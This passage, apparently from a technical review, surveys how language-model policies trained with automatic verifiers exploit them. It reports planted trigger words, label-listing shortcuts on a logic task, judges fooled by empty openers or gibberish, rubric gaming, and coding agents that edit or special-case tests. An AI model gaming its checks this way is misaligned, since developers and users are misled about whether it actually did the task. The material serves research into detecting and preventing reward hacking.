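Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, even though a reward that ignores the answer has a J of 0 and should teach the model nothing. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a co-author's account on Interconnects, gives gains of 15.8 percentage points with random rewards, 21.2 with rewards only for wrong answers and 24.6 with correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi quote higher figures from the paper, 21.4 for random rewards and 29.1 for correct ones. Llama and OLMo models showed no such gains.

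Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops the increase. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops it from rising. Random updates therefore favour what the model already tends to write. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes reasoning in code, which helps it solve mathematics problems.

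*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, random rewards gave unstable results, and inverted rewards caused its performance to collapse. These arithmetic results are close to what J predicts.

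Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They argue that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything and that clipping mainly makes its outputs less varied. They also found gains in models outside the Qwen family and attribute them to the strength of the starting model.

The newest account, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), replaced the questions with random tokens. Training OLMo-2 with random rewards had sharply different effects depending on whether those tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. There was no question to remember or answer correctly, so the paper concludes that random rewards can make an ability the model already has easier to use.

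The dispute remains open because these explanations could each be partly right and the studies differ in their models, prompts and clipping. For now, a higher score after training is weak evidence that a verifier works unless the same model gains clearly less from random rewards and the test problems are newer than the model.

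## How training finds and amplifies a verifier's false positives

Many errors in real verifiers depend on what an answer contains rather than occurring at random, so a policy can learn to cause them. If a verifier accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, a policy gets the reward every time it uses the phrase, and training makes the phrase more common. Whether this happens depends on the policy as well as the verifier.

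### What makes a false positive exploitable

For training to amplify a false positive, the verifier must accept a wrong answer, the policy must produce such an answer at least occasionally, and that answer must receive a higher reward than the policy's alternatives.

Suppose a policy writes eight wrong answers to a hard problem, and a flaw in the verifier makes it accept one. That answer gets an advantage of about +2.65, like the single accepted program in the earlier GRPO example, and each of the others gets about −0.38. A single right answer among seven wrong ones would get the same advantage, so the update reinforces the false positive as strongly as it would a real solution. If the group also contained three right answers, the update would favour them and the false positive equally.

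Training can reinforce such answers even if the policy rarely writes them. If one answer in 1,000 triggers the flaw, about 0.8% of groups of eight answers contain one. With 64 problems per training step, roughly one such group appears every two steps, and a run lasts for hundreds of steps.

The third condition depends on how often honest attempts pass. In a large group where the verifier accepts a share p of the answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). If honest attempts pass 90% of the time, a shortcut that always passes has an advantage of about 0.33. If they pass 10% of the time, its advantage is about 3. The incentive to take a shortcut is therefore strongest on the tasks where honest attempts pass least often.

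These conditions don't predict when exploitation will start. In coding experiments, *SimHack* (2026) found that the same starting policy hacked very differently under different training settings. It also found that a policy that hacked more at the start did not necessarily reach a high rate of hacking sooner.

### Planted triggers in an arithmetic checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in an otherwise exact verifier. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table shows how often two small models answered correctly after training with each verifier.

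| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Also accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Also accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Also accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Also accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors did the least damage, although they let through half of all wrong answers. Accuracy rose and then levelled off early with "Certainly", but with "python" it fell almost to zero, far below where the models had started.

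The plateau and the collapse begin in the same way. The policy learns to include the trigger, the verifier then accepts nearly every answer, and the policy learns nothing more from groups with equal rewards. The outcomes differ because the policy learns different behavior along with each trigger. With "Certainly", it opens with that word and then does the arithmetic mostly correctly, while with "python" it writes something that looks like a Python program and makes up the output.

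Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from an exact verifier:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) · Σ A*(y), summed over the answers y in S_t,

where S_t is the set of answers that contain trigger t and A*(y) is the advantage of answer y under the exact verifier. For example, if four of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. A phrase that appears in three right answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of +0.5. If it appears in one right answer and three wrong ones, the figure is −0.5.

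They then trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of these runs show the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Share of answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

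Phrases that usually accompany correct work led to a plateau. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy that exploited it ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about as strongly associated with wrong answers as "reason step by" but less than half as common, and the policy stopped using it. The verifier always passed answers with the phrase, but it also always passed correct answers without it, and the policy probably learned to write those before it could learn to exploit the phrase. Each phrase in this experiment appeared in 5 to 15% of answers at the start of training, so the results don't show what happens with much rarer triggers.

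A flaw that works only some of the time is less dangerous. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the policy did not exploit the flaw, and training was only slightly slower than with the exact verifier. At 80%, training was much slower, but accuracy no longer collapsed completely. The paper gives no cause. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a low conditional advantage, but conditional advantage is defined with the exact verifier, so it doesn't depend on how often the flaw works. A likelier explanation is that once the policy solves more than half the problems, a trick that passes half the time earns less reward than trying to solve them, while a trick that always passes earns at least as much however accurate the policy becomes.

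A verifier's false positive rate before training does little to predict how much harm its errors will do during training. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted by allowing only those above the right answer or only those below it. This lowered the initial false positive rate but led to worse results, especially for OLMo, apparently because the policy learned to guess consistently high or low. The same flaw can also harm one model and not another. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger did it no harm.

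Using the exact verifier on one step in ten was enough to remove most of the damage in the runs that would otherwise have plateaued. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger, but alongside correct reasoning. All these flaws were artificial and the task was simple, though a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern of plateaus and collapse.

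### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

A verifier can also be exploitable because it checks too little. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a logic task in which a model must find a rule that explains which trains go east. In a small example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. The verifier checks only whether the model's answer gives the right direction for each listed train, so it also accepts an answer that lists train0 as eastbound and train1 as westbound.

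Helff and colleagues solve this by testing each answer a second time on a renamed version of the problem. The software gives every train and car a new name but keeps the colours and other features. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it refers to train0, which no longer exists. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the renamed one.

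Two trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model differed only in the check that supplied the reward. When the original check supplied it, both checks' scores rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. When the renamed check supplied the reward, the gap stayed near zero. Each check was used in only one run, but the difference is large.

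Finished models take the same shortcut, mostly on hard tasks. GPT-5-nano took it on 184 of the 250 tasks in the hardest group, while the larger GPT-5 took it on one. On the same tasks, GPT-5 mini took the shortcut 0 times at low reasoning effort, 18 times at medium and 59 times at high. The share of tasks it solved properly also rose, from 8% to 44%.

None of the models without RLVR training took the shortcut, but this comparison is weaker evidence than the training runs. Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. OLMo-3 32B, which had RLVR training, took none in 1,000 tasks, and OLMo-3.1, which had longer RLVR training, took 13.

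The renamed check closes this loophole but not every similar one. A model could describe each eastbound train by its own combination of features, and that answer would still pass after the renaming, even though it isn't the simple rule the task asks for.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

A growing share of false positives doesn't always make a policy less accurate. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when it does, for a verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, which is also the average reward, and let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of right answers is then p(1 − q), and its rate of change is

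(1 − q) · dp/dt − p · dq/dt.

The first term is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers, and the second is the correctness lost because more of the accepted answers are wrong. Reward rises while correctness falls when the second is larger:

p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt.

Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of answers and 20% of those are wrong, so the policy is right 40% of the time. If training raises acceptance to 60% and 30% of accepted answers are wrong, the policy is right 42% of the time, a slight improvement despite more hacking. If 40% of accepted answers are wrong instead, the policy is right only 36% of the time, even though its reward has risen by the same amount.

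Moya and colleagues also derive when q grows. Let g, h and n be the directions in the model's parameters that most quickly raise the log-probability of right answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers. Then q grows whenever

(h − g) · (g − n) + q · ‖h − g‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if a change that favours right answers over rejected ones also tends to favour accepted wrong answers over right ones. The second term is never negative, and it increases with q, so hacking can reinforce itself. In one of their simulations, correctness kept rising when 10% of the policy's accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the beginning at 50%. The derivation assumes exact, very small updates, and the directions change during training, so growth at one moment doesn't guarantee growth later.

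A developer can't detect this from the training record alone. The record contains the tasks, answers, verdicts and updates, and it would look the same if every accepted answer were right. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor using only this record can reliably tell the two cases apart, however much data it has. The developer needs other information, such as knowledge of the task or a separate check of some answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), for example, scores every output with an exact verifier while a flawed one supplies the reward.

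Moya and colleagues propose a correction based on audits, in which a reliable source labels some of the accepted answers right or wrong. The method first calculates the parameter change that would most quickly make the wrong answers found by the audit less likely. Because this change could also suppress right answers, the method removes the part that would affect the overall acceptance rate and adds the rest to the normal update. The acceptance rate then rises as fast as it would without the correction, so any reduction in wrong accepted answers is matched by an increase in right ones. The guarantee holds only if the audits cover all the accepted errors and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the reward's push towards them.

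They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B with a task that required replacing a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was correct in those two digits but wrong earlier. Ordinary GRPO led the policy to copy the hint. The verifier accepted 99.4% of the policy's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were right. With the correction, 97.2% were right when the team audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when it audited a quarter of them. The 95.2% figure is more useful, because a developer who can audit every answer could use the audits as the reward. Auditing even a quarter would be a lot of work in a large training run, and real flaws are seldom as uniform as this one.

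### Errors that many tasks share

Two verifiers with the same number of errors can affect training very differently, because a model uses the same parameters for every task. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a theoretical baseline in which sharing parameters doesn't matter. If training with a KL penalty reaches its exact optimum, it multiplies the probability of every accepted answer to a task by the same factor, relative to the rejected ones. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, an accepted wrong answer 10% of the time and a rejected answer 60% of the time. As the penalty shrinks, the rejected answers disappear, and the model ends up right 75% of the time and wrong 25% of the time. It gives accepted wrong answers more often than before, but the ratio of right answers to accepted wrong ones is still three to one.

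Real training departs from this baseline because an update for one task also changes the model's answers to others. Suppose a model tends to give the same wrong answer on many tasks, and the verifier accepts it on a share u of them. Let V be the share of all answers that pass. Before GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the wrong answer's advantage is 1 − V on tasks where it passes and −V on the others, so its average advantage is

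u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

If the wrong answer passes on 60% of these tasks and the overall pass rate is 45%, training makes that answer more common. Once the overall pass rate exceeds 60%, training starts to make it less common. Li and colleagues' full version gives more weight to tasks where the model often gives the wrong answer and where updates strongly affect the other tasks. It still leaves out effects about as large as those it includes, so it only suggests whether the wrong answer will become more or less common.

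One experiment tested whether training amplifies a verifier's false positives more when problems share the same wrong answer. It used 64 multiplication problems and a network of about 100,000 parameters. The verifier accepted the right product and one wrong number for each problem, so its false positive rate stayed constant while the experiment varied how many problems shared a wrong number. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong number, training cut this share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share averaged 16% after training, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, and half ended below the starting level. With a learning rate three times as high, the share rose in all ten runs, by about 60 percentage points on average. When each problem had its own copy of the network, sharing a wrong number made almost no difference.

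The choice of which errors to fix can matter more than the number fixed. Li and colleagues gave a verifier two flaws. It accepted the same wrong number on every problem, and it also accepted a second wrong number that differed from problem to problem. They repaired one flaw or the other. Each repair removed the same number of accepted wrong answers, so counting errors would not distinguish them. After training, the policy was right 98.7% of the time with the shared error removed and 90.9% with the varying errors removed. At the higher learning rate, the difference was 38 points, with a 95% interval from 22 to 55. The average reward was at least 97% in every case, so it wouldn't have revealed the problem.

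Shared parameters probably explain most of the larger difference but not the smaller one. A model with separate parameters for each problem still showed a difference of 6 points.

### Is hacking only inherited?

One objection to this account is that training only brings out hacks the base model already had. This is always true in the sense that training can't reinforce an answer until the model has written it. A stronger version of the objection is that training doesn't raise the share of accepted answers that are hacks, as in Li and colleagues' baseline.

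*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* is the best evidence for the stronger claim. Its models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained on short Python problems with either the original tests, about three per problem, or about a hundred extra ones. In the main experiment, training with the original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points compared with the extra tests, but lowered accuracy on other problems by only 0.20 points, which could be due to chance. Training could have exploited the original tests, because in 12 to 14% of the groups with any passing program, every passing program was wrong. Yet the share of passing programs that were wrong did not grow over 400 steps. When the researcher sampled the untrained models again, they made the same characteristic mistakes on most of the problems examined.

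These wrong programs passed by accident, each through a gap in one problem's tests. On the problem with the most persistent errors, no two of the 55 wrong programs were identical, so training had no single trick to reinforce. Li and colleagues suggest that this is why training didn't amplify the errors, but they haven't tested this explanation on these models.

The results differ when one shortcut works on every task. In Helff and colleagues' training run, the two checks gave nearly equal scores at first, so the starting model can't have taken the shortcut often. By the end, the shortcut accounted for a large part of the reward. An identical model trained with the renamed check showed no such increase, so the reward caused it.

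In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models solve arithmetic puzzles by editing code, but they can also pass by tampering with the puzzle or its test. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and 1.2% of these were cheats. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated, but reinforcement learning then raised the cheating rate to between 80 and 90% in two of them. Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero.

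So the earlier training taught some of these models a way to cheat, and reinforcement learning made it their usual behaviour. The earlier training also seems to have influenced how they cheated. Khalifa and colleagues examined a fine-tuned model that tampered almost exclusively with the test, and one that had learned to cheat without fine-tuning, which changed the puzzle instead.

Less direct evidence also points to amplification. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning, but calls the comparison only suggestive. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how often a stronger panel rejected criteria that a weak language model judge had newly credited. The rejected share started at about 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training.

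The stronger claim therefore holds for some scattered errors but not in general. This limits what a developer can learn by sampling a model before training. Sampling would have revealed the mistakes that the weak Python tests let through, because the untrained models already made them often. It could easily have missed the cheating in *Countdown-Code*, because the rate of cheating was close to zero when reinforcement learning began.

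## Learned judges as rewards, and how they are fooled

An automatic reward for mathematics or science can come from a rule-based checker or a language model judge. The judge can recognise right answers that the checker would reject for their wording, but it usually accepts more wrong answers too, and a policy trained on its rewards can learn which wrong answers it accepts.

### Rules against judges

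Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on answers to problems from four mathematics datasets, using GPT-4o's labels as the standard. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right. But the checkers also rejected 14% of right answers on average, 22% on one of the harder datasets, and over 40% on general science questions. They rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to parse.

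Rejecting right answers holds back training. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, of which 38.5% were right. Correcting such errors raised the trained policy's score from 51.8 to 54.5. Some learned verifiers instead accept too many wrong answers, but one neural reward model they cite accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

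Huang and colleagues checked answers with rules first, then sent only the rejected ones to a small language model that had not been specially trained as a judge. Qwen2.5-7B trained with this combined reward averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when trained with the rules alone. Training took about a quarter longer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that using a strong judge as the reward matters more when answers are harder to check by rule.

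The team then fine-tuned the small model to judge better. On answers that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But the policy trained with this better judge peaked at only 55.6%. After about 450 training steps, the policy's reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of its answers fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single symbol, such as "{", or a long stretch of gibberish, which the judge accepted.

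In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, explained that it had used no neural reward model to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, because policies may hack such models in large-scale reinforcement learning. It added that retraining the reward model takes extra compute and complicates the process.

### Why a classifier held up

Huang and colleagues next gave various judges 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answers to 471 problems. The fine-tuned judge, which writes out its reasoning before deciding, accepted between 11% and 35% of the answers in each of six representative categories. The larger version of xVerify, a classifier that gives only a verdict, accepted at most 1.1%. When xVerify supplied the reward, its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, and accuracy did not collapse.

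They suggest two reasons. The first is that a judge that reasons in writing can go wrong before it reaches a verdict, for instance by accepting a claim at the start of the answer that the answer is correct. A classifier avoids this because it writes no reasoning. The second is that a classifier's training focuses on telling right answers from wrong ones, which may teach it to ignore irrelevant features of the text. The experiments don't separate these two explanations, and xVerify also differs from the other judges in its training data.

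The tests also don't explain why the policy hacked the fine-tuned judge and not the original small model, even though the original accepted gibberish about twice as often (20.8% of the time, compared with 10.6%). Huang and colleagues think their policies were too weak to find the original's flaws. If so, a stronger policy might still find them.

### A policy that stopped solving problems

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a more extreme failure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as judge, and gave the judge a reference answer to each question. The 7B model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 separate questions, 94.26% of its responses consisted only of "Thought Process:", and most of the rest were openers such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

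To see how common the flaw was, the team tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, using ten responses that contained no answer. Some were stock openers, and others were a single punctuation mark or a blank space. The table shows how often each judge accepted them.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
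| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 160,000 verdicts | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 added openers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges are now old, but their failure is still surprising because they only had to compare the response with the reference answer. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare their own answer with the reference, ignoring the response. Removing the question from the prompt prevents this, and it cut Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended questions, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

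The last row of the table shows their remedy. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these sentences as incorrect and added them to the training data. The new judge agreed with human verdicts about as well as before. But most of the improvement came from ordinary training on the 160,000 verdicts, which had already cut the average from 12.6% to 1.1%.

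This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning made their judge easier to fool in most categories. One difference is that Zhao's trained judges reply only YES or NO, while Huang's judge reasons before answering. Asking the untrained Qwen2.5-7B to reason, and taking a majority of five verdicts, raised its average from 12.6% to 40.4%, which supports the idea that written reasoning makes a judge easier to fool. But the same change lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average from 66.8% to 50.9%, so leaving out the reasoning isn't enough to make a judge safe. Training on a large number of verdicts probably matters more.

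### What still gets past a retrained judge

People had picked the ten empty responses. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) searched automatically for short, natural-looking strings that a policy might plausibly write. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, the judge accepted at least one string in the collection in place of more than 90% of wrong answers. That is a worst case, since a collection can contain hundreds of strings and a typical string worked about 30% of the time. When the team added a string to the end of the wrong solution instead of replacing it, the success rate was 58% against Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics judge, 27.5% against a small Llama model, and at most 23% against Qwen and Gemma judges. It was zero against the judge that Zhao and colleagues had retrained.

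Li and colleagues then retrained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge to reject such strings, and used it to train a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on MATH problems. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000. Five of ten runs collapsed with the original judge, and none with the retrained one. The average number of wrong answers accepted fell from 655 to 42. In the original runs, most of the accepted wrong answers were empty, which the policies had learned to produce during training. The retrained judge rejected nearly all of these, although its training data contained only other kinds of strings.

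About 12% of the answers that the retrained judge rewarded were still wrong, and two of the ten policies still ended up writing very short responses. Retraining worked less well for Omni-Judge. Before retraining, it accepted 30% of wrong answers when the team replaced them with strings found on other families of models. After simple retraining on strings from its own family, it accepted 32%. The rate fell to 10% only when the team retrained it on equal shares of nine kinds of string.

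The variety of the strings mattered more than their number. Ten strings covering all nine kinds lowered Omni-Judge's rate to 4%, but fifty strings, mostly of two kinds, raised it to 99.9%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

A judge can also pass a test with known strings and still fail in a way the test doesn't cover. In Li and colleagues' tests, a judge called general-verifier accepted fewer than 4% of wrong answers on every dataset, but all five training runs that used it as the reward collapsed. The policies wrote solutions that stopped before reaching an answer, and the judge made up an answer and approved it. Zhao and colleagues had found that the same judge accepted a blank space as the answer to 66.8% of MATH problems, while Li and colleagues recorded almost no errors when they tested the same ten responses. The two teams must have queried the judge differently, so the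 result of even a simple test depends on how the judge is queried.

### Rewarding style over substance

Process reward models, which score each step, give a policy other ways to earn reward without solving the problem. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on AIME problems with a process reward model's scores as the only reward. With a small reward model from Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With a larger one from Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy dropped to zero.

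The Qwen model identifies the first wrong step, so the team scored each solution by its worst step. The policy learned to write a single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it contains no mistake, and there is no later step to lower the score. The Skywork model estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and the team used its estimate after the last step. With that reward, the policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions.

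Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork model was rewarding by rephrasing the policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had scored 0.246, so 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on wording. The other 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning either, since accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero.

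Tests before training might have missed both problems. Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered a larger Skywork model's score by only 0.02 on average. The Qwen model had resisted a direct search for text that would raise its scores, but the policy still fooled it.

This was a severe test, because a policy this small solves almost no AIME problems, which left few right answers to reward. But accuracy can also fall sharply on easier problems. Gupta and Joshi report that a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when Agrawal used a process reward model's scores as the only reward.

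Text that only looks technical can also fool a judge. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps. Its verifier compares each action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a reference action. Fixed details, such as which email the agent replied to, must match exactly, and a language model judges whether free text has the right meaning. In search tasks, the only action to check is the final message to the user, so the verdict depends heavily on the judge.

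During training, a policy learned to fill this message with increasingly complex strings that looked like code. In one case, the user asked which contact appeared most often in the calendar. The judge accepted a message that promised the result but continued with a tangle of "if" conditions and never named anyone. Froger and colleagues added a check of the message's style, identical for every task, and saw no hacking in later experiments.

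The exact comparisons also limit how much the judge has to decide. On 450 hand-labelled records of agents' work, the full verifier had 99% precision and 95% recall, compared with 53% and 83% when the same language model judged everything at once. The records came from running various models on the benchmark's tasks, so these results don't measure how well the verifier resists a policy trained against it.

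### Wrong verdicts and wrong criteria

Many questions, such as requests for medical advice, have no single right answer to compare with. Developers often use a rubric for these, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight:

reward = Σ w_k g_k / Σ w_k,

where w_k is the weight of criterion k and g_k is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 if not.

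Suppose a rubric for a question about fever gives 5 points for stating the maximum dose of a painkiller and explaining why exceeding it is dangerous, 3 for saying when to see a doctor, and 2 for advising the patient to drink fluids. One answer states the maximum dose but doesn't explain the danger, and meets the other two criteria. A careful judge gives it a reward of 0.5, for 5 of the 10 points, but a careless judge gives it 1. A second answer meets all three criteria but adds that antibiotics cure flu. Even a perfect judge gives this answer 1, because no criterion mentions false claims, so correcting this reward requires a better rubric.

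*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured the two problems separately. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the criteria it wrongly credited grew more common during training. When GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive judge, supplied the reward instead, the panel of three frontier models rejected 15 to 21% of newly credited criteria in medicine and 19 to 28% in science, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended. Gupta and Joshi report a similar difference in Plesner's coding experiments, where the best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge.

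The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. Of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, 36% had several parts and the answer met only some of them, as with the missing danger in the example. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer did not state, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim.

A stronger judge did not solve the second problem. Strong judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's when they applied the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers without it. Training had improved completeness and performance on criteria that only require an answer to mention something, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance had declined. A likely explanation is that a policy can meet more of these criteria by writing longer answers with more claims, though the evidence is only correlational.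 The judges without a rubric are also language models, so their preference doesn't prove that the trained policy's answers were worse.

Running a panel of frontier models throughout training is expensive, so the study also proposes a cheaper warning sign. At regular intervals, the policy answers a set of prompts with the rubric included, and the software calculates how much less likely the policy would be to write the same answers without it. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it closely tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through, while the judge's own scores kept rising almost to the end. However, the gap can't show that the rubric is missing a criterion, because it measures only how well the policy has absorbed the rubric.

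*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each training step so that a policy can't rely on a fixed template to earn the reward. This doesn't supply criteria missing from the rubric. Policies can also get higher scores from rubric judges through flattery, self-praise or length. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge to study how such hacking begins.

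### A judge that has to find real errors

DeepSeek itself later trained a model against a learned judge, with good results. The model, DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. A rule can't check such a proof, so DeepSeek trained a verifier to list a proof's errors and score it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has only minor flaws, and 0 if it has a fatal one. Mathematical experts supplied the first scores, and DeepSeek rewarded the verifier more the closer its score came to theirs.

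A verifier can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invents the error that justifies it. DeepSeek trained a second verifier to check whether the errors in the first one's report exist and justify the score, and made its rating part of the first verifier's reward. The average quality of the reports, as rated by the second verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate.

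The policy also had to assess its own proofs and was rewarded partly for accurate assessments, so it earned more by admitting an error than by hiding it. As its proofs improved and became harder to judge, DeepSeek retrained the verifier on them. The last rounds needed no human labels, because DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each proof and used the second verifier to confirm the reported errors. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam university competition, which it could not have done if it had only learned to fool its verifier.

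The judges that policies hacked in the other experiments stayed fixed during training, while DeepSeek kept updating its verifier on the policy's latest work. Its verifier also had to support a low score with specific errors, much as ARBITER, the code verifier, had to produce an input on which a faulty program fails. The updates, the requirement to identify errors, or the expert labels the verifier started from could explain why it remained reliable.

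The second verifier gives less protection against false positives, because when the first verifier misses an error, it reports nothing for the second to check. Running the first verifier repeatedly helps only if the runs don't all miss the same errors. Even different judges often miss the same ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges together provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

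## Coding agents that pass the check without doing the task

A policy that only writes text can exploit a judge only through that text, but a coding agent can also read files, edit them and run commands, so it can sometimes change the check instead of doing the task.

### Gaps, tampering and leaked answers

Suppose an agent has to write the base-conversion function, and its working folder also contains the tests. It could exploit a gap in the tests by returning the expected strings for the tested inputs and ignoring all others. It could tamper with the tests so that they accept anything. It could also copy a finished solution that someone had left in a place it can access. Running the submitted program on an untouched copy of the tests, and then on new inputs, usually distinguishes these cases.

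| What the agent did | Passes untouched tests | Works on new inputs | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-cased the tested inputs | Yes | No | Hidden or more varied tests |
| Edited the tests | Usually not | Usually not | Tests that the agent can't change |
| Copied a leaked solution | Yes | Yes | Removing the solution |

An agent can exploit a gap between the check and the task without meaning to. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), the visible tests check each feature of a program separately, while held-out tests combine the features as a user would. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the held-out ones may contain a deliberate shortcut or just a bug. Tampering is easier to recognise, because an agent asked to write a function seldom has a good reason to edit its tests.

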